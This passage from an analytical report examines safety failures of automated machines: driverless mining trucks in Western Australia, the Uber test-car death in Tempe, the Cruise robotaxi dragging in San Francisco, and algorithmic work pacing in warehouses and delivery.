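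Stricter discipline does little to fix a guard that stops the line 12 times a shift. Engineers can move or shield the sensor so that dust no longer triggers it, add a slow mode for watching a fault, and put the parts that need regular attention outside the fence. Tibbott died after going to clean a sensor. If he could have reached it from outside the fence, he would not have needed to go near the arm.

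## Driverless haul trucks in Western Australia: people the traffic system does not account for

Driverless haul trucks are harder to fence off than a robot that stays in one place. They can weigh 400 tonnes, and they share dirt roads with graders, water carts and supervisors' cars. The roads also move as the pit grows. Mines in Western Australia therefore rely heavily on a traffic control system, which records where vehicles are and which stretch of road each driverless truck may use. In 2014 one of these trucks turned across the path of a water cart at a junction that had no signs or markings. In 2019 two stopped trucks drove off as two workers were about to climb aboard.

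### How the system directs traffic

An operator in a control room gives a truck a task, such as collecting a load from a certain excavator, and the truck follows a route through a digital map of the mine. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes a central system that reserves each section of road for one truck at a time. Screens show the reserved section as a line in front of the truck, called its permission line.

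Staff survey the pit, build the map and update it as the digging moves. Pascoe (2023) lists this work among the jobs left for people once the trucks have no drivers, along with calling trucks in to load and clearing objects the trucks detect in their path.

Crewed vehicles carry equipment that reports their position to the central system. The system keeps a boundary around each one, and if the boundary touches road reserved for a driverless truck, the truck brakes. A screen in the crewed vehicle shows the driver nearby trucks and their permission lines. A vehicle without this equipment must travel with an escort that has it.

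The incident reports show no such boundary for people on foot. Mines control who enters the area where the trucks run, and the crew of a light vehicle can electronically lock part of it to keep trucks out during an inspection or a breakdown. The trucks also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect obstacles. According to Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, the trucks were poor at detecting obstacles to the side and could not tell tumbleweed from a road divider or an unregistered vehicle.

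If a truck's sensors miss a crewed vehicle, the central system still has the vehicle's reported position. If the vehicle stops reporting, the system holds nearby trucks in place, and their sensors still work. If the map differs from the ground, the system still has the vehicle's position, but the vehicle's driver may not know where the truck will go. A person on foot has fewer safeguards, because only the truck's sensors can detect them if the crew forget to lock the area.

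People can also override the sensors. In some of the incidents that Pascoe, McGough and Jansz studied, a truck detected an earth bank that nobody had surveyed into the map. Somebody cleared the alert, and the truck reversed over the bank because its destination was on the other side. Detecting an obstacle correctly also does not help if the truck cannot stop. These trucks do not detect wet roads, so staff have to lower the speed limit when it rains, and several trucks have slid out of their lanes while braking hard.

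### A junction that existed only in the map

The water cart collision happened on 16 August 2014. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a report funded by NIOSH, place it at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, driverless trucks were hauling waste rock on the night shift. To get one of them under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor, a control room operator directed it to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop.

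The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the intersection on the ground. A water cart, which sprays the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck's assigned path, recognised the path late and tried to swerve out of the way. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

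The truck detected the cart in its path while travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour, but WorkSafe WA found that its speed and response time left it unable to prevent the collision. At that speed a truck covers 11 metres every second. Suppose, using invented figures, that the truck takes one second to react and then slows by two metres per second each second. It would travel about 42 metres before stopping, and a cart approaching at the same speed would cover another 73 metres in that time. To avoid a collision, the truck would have to start reacting when the two were at least 115 metres apart.

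It probably had much less warning than that. Until the truck began to turn in front of it, the cart was just an oncoming vehicle in its own lane, which is no reason to brake on a two-way road.

The map contained a junction that was not visible on the ground, and the driver, who relied on signs and road markings, did not know the truck's route. The cart carried a screen for following the truck's path, so the system presumably had the cart's position. At Flat Rock, by contrast, the machine had no information about Robert Williams. A person had ordered the turn, so no software had weighed the cart's safety against a quicker trip.

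WorkSafe WA listed the crossing paths, the unmarked intersection and the truck's speed and response time as direct causes. It listed two contributory causes: the mine's poor process for planning and assigning roads in the control system, and the driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path despite the screen. Fixing the first seems more useful. Someone had opened the loop to trucks before anyone had marked the intersection or told the drivers about it. A mine could prevent a repeat by having the software keep a new road closed until a person in the pit confirms that its signs are up.

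Pascoe, McGough and Jansz report that a function for predicting where crewed vehicles are heading arrived in the state's mines only after this collision. It lets a truck slow down before its path crosses theirs, but it works only for vehicles that report their positions.

A driverless machine can also enter a work area that is correctly marked on the ground if its digital map is wrong. In May 2018, staff at another open pit updated the digital boundary of a driverless drilling rig so that it could move to a new spot, but the new boundary was incorrect. Because the rig followed the boundary in its software, it drove across a line of cones into an area where a crew was working with another drill. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recount that workers saw it behind the crewed drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away.

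### Drivers who have to watch a screen

Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, reviewed 53 summaries of driverless truck incidents that mines had reported to the state regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. In the most common kind of incident, which accounted for 18 of the 53, a crewed vehicle moved into a driverless truck's reserved path. Seven of those 18 ended in a collision.

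In several cases the driver was using the screen when the danger arose. In December 2014 a light vehicle and a truck stopped about four metres apart at a junction, and investigators found that the driver had been concentrating on a screen between the front seats. A month later another driver could not find a truck's permission line and was zooming out to look for it when the truck's headlights turned towards him. In 2019 a water cart driver dazzled by a lighting tower checked the display instead, misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from it.

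A screen like this gives a driver information that a road sign cannot, but the driver has to look away from the road to read it. It also makes the driver responsible for noticing a conflict that the central system may already have the data to predict. An audible warning when a truck's reserved path is about to cross the vehicle's own would be easier to use at night, if it did not sound so often that drivers learned to ignore it.

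A truck that belongs to the traffic system can also be briefly missing from its records if it is registered too late. In October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and the system created a single lane so that others could pass. A worker climbed in to recover the stopped truck manually and drove it up the ramp. Its equipment had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and the worker had no indication of this. A second truck was passing from behind, out of the worker's sight, and the two collided.

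Some drivers may instead trust the trucks too much. In January 2018 a light vehicle failed to give way and drove through an intersection, passing less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked to a stop. The driver did not stop or report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver relied on the truck to brake, though the summary does not establish this. They point out that the same behaviour on a wet road could plausibly kill someone. Ten of the 53 incidents involved a loss of traction on wet roads.

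### Two trucks that had only paused

On 29 December 2019, a communications trailer failed at an open pit, reducing the wireless coverage that the haulage system needs, and two driverless trucks stopped. Mine staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not move on their own, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away manually. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mines department (DMIRS), explains why this belief was wrong.

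The two trucks were still connected, but some crewed vehicles nearby had lost communications, and the system had projected a "safety bubble" around those vehicles. This is a sensible precaution, because a vehicle that has stopped reporting may have moved since the system last recorded its position. The bubble held the two trucks in "exception mode", in which a truck brakes and waits.

Staff were then told to deactivate the vehicles in the area. As the operators walked up to the trucks, somebody deactivated the last vehicle that had lost communications, and the bubble disappeared. Nothing was now stopping the trucks, so they resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab, braked and switched to manual. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

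As in the hypothetical warehouse, the system treated space as free by default. An entry for a vehicle had kept the trucks still, and two people on foot were unknowingly relying on it for protection. Once staff removed that entry, the system had no record that the two people were there.

A stopped truck may be waiting for a condition to clear, or somebody may have prevented it from moving, and the two look much alike from a few metres away. DMIRS distinguishes a truck in exception mode, which is unsafe to approach, from a suspended truck. Exception mode protects the vehicle that triggered it and lasts only as long as the trigger. A person about to climb a ladder needs a stop that lasts until they choose to end it, as a lockout does. The ban on automatic restarts in factories serves the same purpose. At this mine, removing an obstacle was enough to start the trucks, and the horn was the only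 warning. The horn gave the operators a moment to react, which Williams did not have at Flat Rock.

The trucks had lights that showed their mode, but the operators did not observe them. DMIRS thought that earlier communication faults might have made the staff less alert to the danger. It also listed these contributory causes: the network had limited backup, staff could override critical safety controls, the truck's modes were poorly understood, and the trucks "did not detect a person about to board".

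In response, DMIRS required mines to review their boarding procedures. Mines had to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. They also had to assess the risks of letting staff override a safety control, train and test their staff, and maintain robust networks. Finally, they had to consider moving a stranded truck by remote control or by having it follow another vehicle. Moving the truck in either way is the strongest measure because nobody has to walk up to it. Even with better training, safety still depends on a person reading a light correctly in the dust. DMIRS did not require mines to fit a sensor that would keep a truck still while somebody stands beside it, although it had named the failure to detect people as a cause.

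Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that every part of the system worked as its designers intended. They argue that a risk assessment that considers only component failures will miss such cases, and recommend adding methods that examine how people and machines interact. This accident closely fits Leveson's account of how accidents happen.

### What the rules require

The main local guidance is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice issued under the state's mine safety act of 1994. A mine could meet its legal duties without following the code if the result was at least as safe, but a court could use the code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. Mine operators and equipment makers helped write it.

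The code recommends separating driverless trucks from crewed vehicles where possible, and considering separate roads for light vehicles. Mines need to control access to the trucks' area. The system needs several layers of protection and should shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails. Safety should at least match what a crewed mine could reasonably achieve, even when communications are lost. Changes to the system need approval beforehand and a review afterwards.

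Both incidents involved hazards that the code lists. These include the "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground", which happened at Jimblebar the year before publication, as well as restarting a truck remotely without a proper view of the situation and approaching failed equipment. The near miss at the two stopped trucks came four years later, when the industry sent two people into this danger even though it already had written guidance on it.

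The code also defines a safe state as a condition, whether the machine is running or shut down, in which a hazardous event is unlikely "if autonomous activity continues". The two trucks were never in a safe state by that definition, because their continued autonomous activity was a hazard to the people beside them.

ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. The NSW Resources Regulator, which regulates mining in New South Wales, quotes several definitions from the standard's 2019 edition in its guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020). A "perception system" consists of sensors that detect, locate and recognise a potential feature of interest. An "autonomous operating zone" is a designated area in which machines have authority to run in autonomous mode. The regulator warns mines not to assume that the zone is empty of people, because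 inspectors, repairers, road crews and drivers changing shifts all have work to do there. It tells mines to assess the risk to pedestrians, whether or not they are authorised to be there, and to treat one death as the maximum reasonable consequence of an encounter between a machine and one person.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say the code and the 2019 standard are among the existing documents that pay too little attention to how people and automation work together. They want suppliers to plan for this when a mine buys the equipment. The two incidents support this view. Marking a junction and labelling a truck's mode are simple tasks, but the control system let trucks use the junction when it had not been marked, and the operators approached the trucks without checking the mode labels.

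### How many trucks, and whether they hurt fewer people

Mines worldwide had 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and one forecast put the total above 1,800 by the end of 2025. That forecast may have been too low, since the supplier EACON said in a July 2026 press release, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia*, that it alone had automated more than 2,500 trucks. Mining Monthly reports that about 80 per cent of the haul trucks at Rio Tinto's mines in the Pilbara, the state's main iron ore region, are autonomous. At the Roy Hill mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes. According to company figures in The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, the first 100 million tonnes took over three years and the latest 100 million took five months.

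Mining companies report large safety gains from driverless trucks. BHP said that Jimblebar had 75 per cent fewer collision incidents than its mines without them, according to AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*. Rio Tinto reported a roughly tenfold difference in near-collisions between its driverless and crewed sites. Both companies had chosen to automate, and the mines they compared can also differ in their roads, traffic and reporting habits.

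The most detailed evidence comes from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, who classified 998 truck incidents at one mine from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, while it changed from crewed to driverless trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine as Jimblebar. Crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, only about a tenth fewer.

The study also reports that the site's overall rate fell by 91 per cent, from 589 incidents per million hours in the first year to 51 in the last. This figure needs caution because the study gives an average of 921 for the whole period, which is higher than the highest yearly rate of 858. The two calculations must use different counts of hours or incidents. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz also found that staff had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" rather than "safety" impacts, so a search of the safety records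 alone would have made the new trucks look better than they were.

The difference in injuries is much clearer. The study counted 136 driver injuries in incidents with crewed trucks and three injuries with driverless trucks, all to people attending to a truck. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, another was hurt aboard a truck during a brake test, and the third put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked still. Dividing by the hours implied by the study's rates gives about 230 injuries per million hours for crewed trucks and six for driverless ones, a gap that would remain wide even if the hours were off by a sizeable amount.

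Most of that gain probably went to the drivers, whose backs, shoulders and necks no longer take the jolts of rough roads and heavy loading. It is good evidence that the fleet hurt fewer people overall, but much weaker evidence about the people who still work around the trucks. Deaths are too rare to show whether one mine became safer for them, since haul trucks were involved in only five fatal incidents statewide between 2000 and 2012. The three injuries also exclude the water cart driver, although that collision happened at the same mine during the study period. To find out whether people outside the trucks are safer, a mine would have to count their injuries separately and divide them by the hours they spend near the trucks, not the hours the trucks drive.

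## Tempe, 2018, and San Francisco, 2023: pedestrians whom automated cars misread

People who work around driverless haul trucks are trained, and most of their vehicles report their positions to a central system. On a city street, an automated car has to rely on its own sensors to detect pedestrians and predict where they are heading. In two crashes in the United States, the sensors detected a pedestrian but the software misjudged her movement or position. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, more than five seconds after first detecting her. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her underneath it as it pulled over.

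### Tempe, second by second

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, is the fullest account of the Tempe crash. The board is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal liability. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system was travelling north on a lit, dry road at about 45 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the central median, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and signs directed pedestrians to it, but the median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, which the city later replaced with rocks.

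The car's data show how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
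| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
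| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit her at about 39 mph, and she died at the scene. It had slowed slightly beforehand only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The system recorded no sensor or computer fault during the trip.

### How each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. Uber's engineers had made three choices about this process that worked badly together.

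The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects, which it labelled "other". It treated these as static and ignored them as obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path.

Each time the woman's label changed, the software treated her latest position as her first. It could not detect from a single position that she was moving across the lanes, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted for a few tenths of a second, the software had a short history to use, but it combined this with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel up the neighbouring lane beside the car, when she was about to walk into the car's own lane.

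The board attributes the wrong prediction to the missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, the discarded tracking history and the software's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian. The missing goal may have mattered least that night, though it is the easiest to criticise. The software labelled her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, so adding a crossing goal for pedestrians would not by itself have helped her. Even without that goal, the software could sometimes predict from a pedestrian's measured speed that they would cross mid-block, provided that their label stayed the same.

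Uber knew that people crossed roads between junctions. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers on the road. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet Uber made almost no provision for these pedestrians in its software.

The car's handling of unknown objects resembles the hypothetical warehouse's rule that squares are free by default. A more cautious default would assume that an unknown object might move into the car's lane. The car would then slow down for some harmless things, such as blowing rubbish, but the software would not have to identify a person correctly before giving her room.

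With a correct prediction, the car would not have needed an emergency stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres from the point where it hit her. Stopping from 44.8 mph in that distance takes steady braking of about 2.7 metres per second squared (m/s²), roughly how hard many drivers brake for a red light. By the time the software calculated that she was in its path, the car was about 22 metres away and needed to brake at more than 8 m/s².

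### One second without braking

Uber's system classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The system did not alert the operator when it began.

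If the hazard remained after one second, the system calculated whether braking within its limits could still prevent a collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking fully to make the impact less severe.

The one-second hold produced the weakest response in the most urgent cases. The car could brake at once if avoiding a crash required braking at 6 m/s² and the jerk stayed within its limit, but it waited a second if 8 m/s² was required. Waiting usually made the collision harder to avoid and could rule out full braking. At Tempe, the car covered about 19 of its remaining 22 metres during the hold.

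A rough calculation suggests that removing the hold would have helped only a little unless Uber had also relaxed the jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. These figures ignore any delay in the brakes. The tyres had enough grip for harder braking than the system was allowed to use. Police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, which in theory was just enough to stop in time if the brakes had acted instantly.

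Uber said it introduced the hold because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. This worry was reasonable, since braking for nothing makes rear-end crashes more likely. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, though the board does not report how many of these followed hard braking. The board accepted that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be reasonable in a system still under development. But it criticized Uber for also ruling out hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, because this removed another layer of protection.

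The limits on deceleration and jerk were hard constraints. When the car could not avoid a collision within those limits, the software gave little weight to the speed of impact. Smooth driving and few false alarms therefore took priority over an emergency stop. Uber's engineers wrote these priorities into the software, assuming that a human operator would brake when the car did not. This differs from optimisation pressure, in which the software itself finds a safety margin and uses it up.

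### The operator as the last protection

Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. The operator at Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. According to the board, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash.

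The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It found that contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The board attributed all three failures to the company's poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

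Some of the board's findings make the operator look less like the main cause. The board wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that better automation makes them more complacent. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber originally put two people in each car but cut this to one in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators' faces, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. In the reviews they did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. The company had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

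She broke a clear rule, and watching the road would probably have prevented the death, but the design gave her very little help. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Even an alarm at the start of the hold would have given her only 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. The hold could work only if the operator was already watching, and Uber had evidence that some of its operators were not. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement.

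### The emergency brakes that Uber had disabled

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from Volvo's system and Uber's.

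Volvo simulated the crash with its systems switched on, using 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and angle of crossing. Emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 runs, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo ran these simulations on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was designed to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at that moment, so it would have been working at the top of its speed range. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general result. Thatcham reproduced the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or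 slowed considerably before hitting it.

The car's factory emergency braking system might have helped because it did not depend on Uber's labels and predictions. It could have served as a simple safety filter, a separate check that overrides a dangerous plan. The board concluded that Uber had removed this layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber's own emergency braking was less capable in some respects.

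### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then its engineers had changed the radar frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's system drove. They had also removed action suppression and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions.

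Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the hold. But a car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so this is weak evidence about the speeds for which Uber had introduced the hold. Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her. Uber's engineers had already studied this crash closely, so the result does not show how well the software would handle a different one.

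Uber again put two people in each test car and added a camera system that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department and hired people with long experience in safety management to lead it.

Regulators changed less. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had added no requirements for other companies that tested with an operator on board. The board recommended that Arizona review a company's safety plan before letting it test. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to make safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them. Submitting one was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had done so, although 62 held permits to test in California alone.

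### San Francisco: a collision in the next lane

The main evidence on the second crash comes from the company involved. In January 2024, Cruise filed two investigations with the California Public Utilities Commission: a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of Cruise's dealings with regulators, and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Cruise had commissioned both, and Exponent relied on data Cruise supplied. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that Quinn Emanuel also represented General Motors and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. This omission leaves a larger gap in the evidence on what executives knew than on how the car moved.

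On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman was crossing the road ahead against a pedestrian signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. It carried her on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the taxi's lane.

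The taxi's software had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it did not account for that possibility when it planned the taxi's route, so it did not predict that she could end up in the taxi's lane.

She landed in front of the taxi 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided touching her only by starting to brake the moment she landed. Earlier braking, even if too late to avoid her, might have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

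Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either, since drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. This is a low standard for a computer that can react faster. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the second impact, and a taxi that began to brake then would have had about two seconds to spare, according to Exponent's stopping calculation. But Exponent also wrote that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and the heavily redacted public version does not reconcile the two statements.

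### A safety manoeuvre based on the wrong position

The taxi stopped less than two seconds after hitting her. It stayed still for under a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her underneath.

This movement was part of a routine designed to reduce danger. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected a collision and chose a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stopped and stayed where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape with another vehicle, because other traffic could hit a car stopped in a live lane.

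The software used its record of nearby objects from just before the collision to locate the impact. The woman was lying too low for the relevant lidar sensors to detect more than one raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact, which counted as less severe than a frontal one and required the taxi to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

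A second error made the pullover possible. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place and moved the car on. Exponent treats the map error as a contributing factor and the software's misclassification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause.

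Unlike Uber's software in 2018, the taxi's collision routine had a cautious rule for unknown objects. It treated anything that was not a vehicle as a person who might be hurt, so the software's intermittent failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the response. The rule did not help because the software had recorded her position incorrectly. Which state is safe depends on what surrounds a machine, as when haul trucks in Western Australia drove off beside two workers. Staying still was right for the taxi only because the woman was underneath it, and the software had no record of her there.

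Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the taxi's left side throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement enough to trigger its traction control, and the left rear wheel began to turn at a different speed from the others. About six seconds after the impact, the software interpreted this difference as a wheel fault and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later, and the software never determined that someone was underneath.

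Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. An automated car could likewise stay still after any collision until it has good evidence that nobody is under or beside it. It would then block traffic after some harmless bumps, and another vehicle might hit it. But wrongly staying still is usually less dangerous to someone underneath the car than wrongly moving.

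### Recall, suspension and reporting requirements

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. It said the taxi in the October collision would have remained stationary with the update, but the recall notice does not explain how the new version makes that decision. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fleet would have from about one such collision every two years to almost five a year.

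By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced on 24 October that the suspension took effect immediately and had no set end date. The department also accused Cruise of failing to disclose at a meeting on 3 October that the taxi had moved again after the collision.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise's representatives had planned to show the full video and let it "speak for itself", so they did not mention the dragging aloud. Internet problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. The firm concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the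 regulators. Cruise's written report to NHTSA the same day also left out the dragging, although the company had already sent the agency a video showing it.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. According to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024), the company had to pay $1.5 million, report regularly on its operations and meet the agency every quarter. Newsday reported that it also had to submit a plan for improving its crash reporting. These terms would help the regulator learn of a dangerous manoeuvre sooner, but they did not set a rule for what a car should do after hitting someone. Cruise made the technical correction through its own recall.

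NHTSA had also been investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's notice closing the investigation, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injury. Quinn Emanuel's report, citing the company, had described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving, but NHTSA's figures make the crash look less isolated. The agency accepted the recall as a remedy for how the cars behaved after a collision, and noted that in all five cases the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. It closed the case in January 2025, when Cruise had ceased business and had no automated cars operating on public roads.

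## Warehouses and delivery platforms that set the pace of work

Unlike the pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco, warehouse pickers and delivery riders each have an account, a location and a performance history in the software that assigns their work. That software can still leave out fatigue, strain, traffic and weather. It also counts time saved by hurrying as a gain, which creates an optimisation pressure that was absent at Flat Rock.

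### A worker recorded as a rate

Researchers have paid most attention to Amazon's warehouses. *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP) under Bernie Sanders, describes three measures of a worker's speed. The "rate" is the number of times she completes a task in an hour, "takt time" is the time allowed for each task, and "time off task" is the time in which she is not actively completing one. According to the report, Amazon does not adjust the rates for extreme heat.

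A warehouse picker who meets her target rate with an aching shoulder gets the same score as one who meets it comfortably, and pausing to rest the shoulder can count against her.

The committee's staff interviewed 135 people but received only 285 documents from Amazon, so the report relies heavily on workers' accounts. Amazon says it does not use quotas. It called the report "wrong on the facts" and its information selective and outdated.

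The most important number for a food delivery rider is the time limit on each order. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation of delivery work, which the website Chuang (2020) translated into English. Restaurants, building managers and customers can hold up a delivery, but the limit stays the same, so the rider has to make up the lost time on the road.

### How a fast month becomes the next target

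Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform sets each month's time limit for a route at the previous month's average delivery time plus two minutes. Riders lose pay when they are late, so they aim to arrive three minutes early in case a lift is full. If the limit starts at 40 minutes, riders average 37, and the next limit is 39. They then average 36, and the limit falls to 38.

The limit drops by a minute a month, although nobody at the platform has decided that riders should hurry. It keeps falling while the riders' three-minute cushion is larger than the platform's two-minute cushion, and stops when riders can't go any faster. A single rider can't stop it by slowing down, because he would lose pay and hardly change the average.

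The average also does not show how riders saved the time, so a minute saved by running a red light lowers the next time limit as much as a minute saved by using a new bridge.

Some of the data may also be wrong. Shine's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* quotes a Shanghai rider who phones customers when he is running late and asks them to click "order arrived" so that he avoids a fine. If the platform learns from those clicks, it counts his late deliveries as on time. Riders and pickers who get hurt or cannot keep up probably drop out of the data too, so the averages describe only the people who can still work at the required speed.

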